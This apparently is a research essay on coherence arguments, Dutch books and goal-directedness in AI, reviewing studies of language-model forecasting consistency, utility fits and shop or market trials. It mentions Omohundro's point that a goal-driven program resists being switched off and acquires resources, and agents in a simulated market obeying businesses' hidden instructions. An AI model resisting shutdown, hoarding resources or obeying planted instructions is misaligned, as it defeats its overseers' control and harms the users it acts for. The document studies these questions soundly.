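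The scope of the goal matters too. Omohundro's chess program has a reason to resist being switched off because its goal doesn't limit how many games it should win, or when or where, as Bales notes of such goals. A program that cares only about winning the current game has much less reason to resist. Bales suggests that we might learn which goals to expect by studying current training methods, or by assuming that successful systems have fairly simple utility functions. Simplicity isn't enough to predict a system's goal, though, because "refuse every offer" is about as simple as a goal can be, and developers will avoid it because the resulting machine would be useless. Bales wonders whether expected utility theory would add much once we knew a system's goals. He recommends using it alongside other models, including game theory.

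Grace replies to Shah that an argument can change what we should expect without ruling anything out. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection. Grace expects an agent that becomes more consistent to stay much as it was, only less conflicted. If it is indifferent between a red ball and anything from 10 to 15 blue balls, it will probably settle on valuing the red ball at about 12 blue ones, and is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin. AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start with ordinary ones, about money, points or clicks. As they become more consistent they will waste less effort, much as a company gets more done when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. Grace therefore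 expects greater consistency to make them more goal-directed on average.

This expectation is reasonable for systems that already pursue something and reform by revising their preferences, but weaker for systems that reform by refusing. The developers of the gym program could stop the waste by having it decline every change of contract. Its user would then stay on the $5 membership, but the program would be no more inclined to pursue savings elsewhere. Grace acknowledges that the arguments don't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, although competition and its makers' preferences may have a similar effect.

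### What adverse selection rewards

Better-informed traders create a different kind of pressure. They take money from consistent agents too, and they are found in ordinary business. When 20 of Vera's 100 customers are informed and each bets on a different ship, quoting 0.4 and 0.6 only lets her break even, and she could do better.

| What Vera can do | Average profit from 100 customers |
|---|---|
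| Trade with everyone | 0 |
| Recognize the informed customers and refuse them | 8 |
| Find out about every ship and refuse losing trades | 24 |

If she can recognize the informed customers, she keeps her average gain of 0.1 on each of the others. If she knows about the ships, she refuses all 20 informed customers and the half of the others who happened to pick the winning side. The remaining 40 trades earn her 0.6 each, so she would pay up to 0.24 per ship for the information, at least until her customers worked out that she had it. She also needs to protect her savings, because an agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. With 2 euros in reserve, she would be broke after losing 0.4 on each of five trades in a row.

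So adverse selection favours agents that model other people, gather information and guard their resources. This behaviour could already be called goal-directed. A system that tries to make profits more likely by studying its customers, buying information and keeping a reserve seems to fit Grace's definition. Its behaviour also resembles two of Omohundro's drives, resource acquisition and self-preservation.

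But a system can have these abilities in a narrow form. A bank's fraud filter estimates which payments are suspicious, asks for more details and stops money from leaving an account. It does this wherever engineers install it and does nothing to stop them removing it. Vera's spread likewise needs only a formula and an estimate of how many customers are informed. Shah has made a similar point about Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to gain power or keep itself running. A critic answered that the comparison fails for generally intelligent systems, because any sufficiently good model of the world will include the fact that resources and survival help with almost any goal. It probably will, but a system can represent that fact without wanting resources for anything.

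The difference would show if Vera's usual source of information disappeared, for example because the harbour closed its log to the public. A filter that depends on the log could refuse all bets and lose nothing to informed traders. A goal-directed trader would look for another way to find out about the ships, perhaps by phoning the crew or bribing the harbour master. The filter is good enough for developers who want a system that avoids losses, but those who want one that keeps making money while its opponents adapt have a reason to build the trader, or to train systems in ways that produce it.

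## What has been measured in AI systems: consistency, exploitation and refusal

Researchers have begun to test AI systems for the weaknesses that Dutch book arguments describe. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's current predictions match the expected value, under the model, of its predictions after new data. The test applies to any system that updates its predictions, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule.

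Suppose a forecasting program gives an event A a probability of 0.6. It will soon learn whether the harbour café stayed open late, which it gives a probability of 0.5. If the café stayed open, the program will change its probability for A to 0.8, and otherwise to 0.2. Its expected future probability for A is therefore 0.5, which differs from its current 0.6. Reason and colleagues measure this mismatch by the total variation distance D, the largest difference between the current and expected future probabilities of any event. Here D is 0.1.

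If the program buys and sells at its own estimates, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book over time, as in Lewis's argument. Reason and colleagues prove that the most he can take for certain is a fraction D/(1 + D) of the program's starting wealth, provided that the program must always hold enough money to cover the contracts it has sold. For D = 0.1 that is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. If the program starts with 1 euro, the bookmaker makes three trades:

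1. He sells the program 0.909 tickets on A at 0.6 each, for 0.545.
2. He pays the program 0.455 for a promise to hand over whatever it thinks 0.909 tickets are worth after the news about the café.
3. After the news, he buys 0.909 tickets from the program at its new estimate. The program receives exactly what it owes him under the promise.

The program's winnings on the tickets it bought cancel its payouts on the tickets it sold, so it ends with 0.909 euros whatever happened to the ship. The bookmaker cannot raise the stakes, because the program has only 0.909 euros left and might have to pay out all of it on the tickets it sold.

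The proof assumes that the program will buy or sell at its estimate. If it instead paid 0.04 less than its estimate when buying and charged 0.04 more when selling, the bookmaker would lose 0.02 per ticket on the same three trades.

Reason and colleagues tested statistical models and neural networks that predict from data. They measured how much a mismatch between a model's current and expected future predictions affected a practical decision: which data to collect next. Two standard formulas for making this decision always agree if the predictions match. In 1,000 simulated environments, the formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on which of eight approximate models was used. No one bet against the models in this study.

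How much a model lost from a disagreement depended mainly on its accuracy. Two models had about the same degree of mismatch, but a disagreement added 0.030 units of log loss (a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened) for one and only 0.0035 for the other. Accurate models could also have mismatched predictions. Versions of TabPFN, a neural network for predicting from tables, were the most accurate on seven of eight real datasets, although TabPFN was far less consistent over time than some less accurate methods. A mismatch therefore shows that a model's decisions may be at risk, but not how much the model will lose.

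### Forecasters that contradict themselves

Language models can also give inconsistent probabilities at a single time. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for probabilities of related events, treated the answers as the opening prices of a market maker like Hanson's, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01. They counted any profit at or above that level as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed this check on more than half the claims.

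Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, but how strongly the two were related depended on the check. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.60 for a check on claims and their negations. On questions based on news articles, the correlations were 0.71 and −0.36. Adjusting forecasts to pass one check did not reliably make them more accurate or help them pass other checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

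Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for the best possible Dutch book instead of using separate checks. They gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 such questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a fresh session. They then computed the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

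In one case a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, and gave the combined range 0.8167. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range gains

(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

whatever the stock does. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although their Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

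These profits are hypothetical, and they assume that the model takes either side of a bet. In the example, the model loses money only if it sells tickets on the two separate ranges at 0.4000 and 0.3833. If the three numbers were only the most it would pay for each ticket, they would satisfy Walley's coherence. Dutch books made only of purchases would still be possible, and Andrews and Sarkar could measure them by running the same search with the model only as a buyer.

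Some of the inconsistency seems to come from answering questions separately. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions at once, its guaranteed losses fell almost to zero. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, made its answers less consistent. A remark that the person's gut feeling was around 70% had one of the largest effects. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models, but its measures compare the possible outcomes of a single event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also checks whether a model gives an event the same probability when the event is described differently. If it doesn't, the event has no single price for the axioms to constrain.

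Making forecasts consistent can improve their accuracy if the correction uses the reasoning behind them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.1 forecaster access to news and tested it on 1,587 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. They also had it forecast related events, trained a smaller language model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind each one, and compared this method with several others.

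| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in errors on probabilities that should add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Adjustment to consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every such error did less for accuracy than averaging ten forecasts, and one of them made the forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the information in the reasoning, not from consistency alone.

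Training could nevertheless push models directly toward consistency. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the size of the best Dutch book against a model as a training signal. Developers would then look for exploitable bets themselves, so the pressure would not depend on a real exploiter finding the model's weaknesses. But this training would reward coherent two-sided prices even in a model that could protect itself by refusing bets, and it would not teach the model to be wary of bettors who know more than it does.

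### Whether preferences fit a utility function

Coherent probabilities are only part of what an expected-utility maximizer needs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. It predicts that the probability of choosing x over y is

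Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the language model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, which fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Their utilities for lotteries were closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

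The test could not detect a refusal to choose, however, because its instructions allowed only the answers "A" and "B". Under these rules, Vera would have to name either her umbrella or the ticket, and her answer would not show that she preferred it. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless treated greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness. To find a preferential gap, a researcher would have to let the model decline, then slightly improve one option and see whether the model still declined.

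*Mind the Gap* (2026) comes closer by letting 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends". When stating their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. This is strong evidence that forced choices hide much indecision. It doesn't show how many of the models had preferential gaps, because "equal preference" suggests indifference and "depends" may be a request for more information. Models may also struggle to recognize gaps in other agents' preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models almost never answered "can't decide" when another agent's stated preferences left a question open.

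Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used small improvements to test the claims of Mazeika and colleagues, though they also forced the models to choose. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. The models then compared each version 20 times with each of 30 other statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of only 59.5% of the comparisons, although the models put two versions of the same outcome in the right order 97.3% of the time.

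This standard is strict, because one changed answer out of 20 can break the pattern. The win rates mostly rose as the versions improved, but the results did not show that larger models are more consistent. In the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model did better than the largest one. Letting the models reason before answering helped more than size did.

| Model | Consistent comparisons without reasoning | Consistent comparisons with reasoning |
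|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Other work supports the original trend. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. The models chose between questions to answer, between professional tasks, and between shorter and longer versions of the same exercise. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, and their preferences were stronger. The two studies are compatible, since a model can avoid cycles among a fixed set of options and still respond erratically when someone rewrites one of them.

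Even when a utility function fits a model's choices well, the model may not work towards the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had set aside for testing. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate. In each prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared work for an outcome the model ranked high with work for one it ranked low.

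The work for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since work produced after a direct appeal for effort beat work produced without one in 76.8% of comparisons. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse. The models' rankings therefore described their answers to questions about outcomes but did not make them try harder to bring about those outcomes. These models seem to fit a utility function without being goal-directed, though the experiment tested only the quality of written work, not long tasks in which a model can choose its own methods.

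### Losses in shops and markets

A forecaster that never trades cannot lose money, so trials in which AI systems buy and sell are a more direct test. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into giving them discount codes and free goods. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what the cubes had cost, and sold them at a loss. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

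Most of these losses had little to do with circular preferences or incoherent probabilities. The model gave discounts because it failed to refuse them, and it lost money on the cubes because it failed to look up available information. With the soft drinks it made the opposite mistake and passed up a good trade. It came closest to inconsistency when it announced an end to discounts and then offered them again within days. A clear rule against selling below cost would have prevented more of the losses than a complete ranking of everything in the shop.

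In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better records of costs and a procedure for checking prices before they replied to customers. Loss-making weeks became rare. A second AI system acting as the shop's manager helped less, because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it turned down. The improvement fits the diagnosis that the earlier model mainly lacked information and discipline about prices. But Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

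Microsoft researchers studied failures to decline on a larger scale in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents act for customers and businesses. Customers' agents tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering a better product. Some businesses used false credentials or hidden instructions, and a few models sent all their payments to those businesses. Customers lost money in these cases because their agents trusted false information, not because they failed to wait for a better offer, as the agents that took the first one did. The researchers varied how businesses tried to persuade customers, but not how much a business knew about the value of what it sold.

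*Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) simulates market making while varying how well informed the market as a whole is. Market makers tended to earn more in better-informed markets, because informed trading kept prices closer to the asset's true value. They lost most to adverse selection when the market price was far from that value, and they also lost money when prices reversed before they could unwind their positions. These losses came from worse information and slow reactions.

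Oberle and Berriaud (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, changed how much one market maker knew and recorded the spreads of its uninformed rivals. The informed maker avoided bad trades and left more of them to the rivals. Even so, the rivals' average spread did not widen in any version of the model, and it narrowed when competition was strong, because a wider spread would have lost them more business than it saved. The study varied a competitor's knowledge, but the stranger Vera worries about is a customer.

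### An experiment with informed customers

None of these studies tests whether a language model widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, or refuses to trade, when its customers know more. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. The experimenter could draw a ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls, hide it, and ask the model either to quote buying and selling prices for a ticket that pays out if the ball is red, or to decline. The urn's known contents fix the model's credence in red at 0.5, so uncertainty about the urn could not explain any response to what the customers know.

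A share m of the customers would have seen the ball, and would trade whenever they could profit. The others would value a ticket at random between 0 and 1 and leave if the price did not suit them. The experimenter would use a new ball for each customer, tell the model how many customers had looked, and instruct it to earn as much as it could. If the model sells at a and buys at 1 − a, its average profit per customer is

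2(1 − m)(1 − a)(a − 0.5) − m(1 − a).

The first term is the gain from uninformed customers, and the second is the loss to informed ones. The table gives the best prices and compares them with two methods that ignore what customers know.

| Share of informed customers | Best buying and selling prices | Profit per 100 customers at the best prices | Profit if it always quotes 0.25 and 0.75 | Profit if it always quotes 0.5 |
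|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 and 0.81 | 5.6 | 5.0 | −10 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 and 0.92 | 0.8 | −2.5 | −20 |
| 0.5 | Decline to quote | 0 | −6.3 | −25 |

A spread alone would prove little, because the model earns most by quoting 0.25 and 0.75 even when no customers are informed. The experimenter would look at how the spread changes with m, and whether the model stops quoting when half of its customers have seen the ball. The first trials should have no competing market makers, since Oberle and Berriaud found that competition can keep spreads from widening.

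Other versions of the experiment could separate the possible causes of a loss. Requiring the model to quote a single price would show how much it gains from being able to refuse. Asking for buying prices on both red and black would reveal any sure losses that do not depend on what the customers know. Since the coffee remark affected GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, some prompts should also mention an irrelevant fact about the customers, to check that the model is responding to what they know.

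The experimenter could test whether the model distinguishes a risky opponent from a harmless one by using the same coin toss and random price that would tell Vera from Wim. If the model still refused trades with positive expected value, it might have learned a general habit of caution. Repeating the test with an urn of unknown contents would show whether it also behaves like Wim.

The experimenter could also let the model look at the ball for a small fee, without telling it about this option. If the model found the option, paid when the information was worth the fee, and tried something else when the experimenter removed the option, it would be acting like a goal-directed trader and not just a formula for setting a spread.
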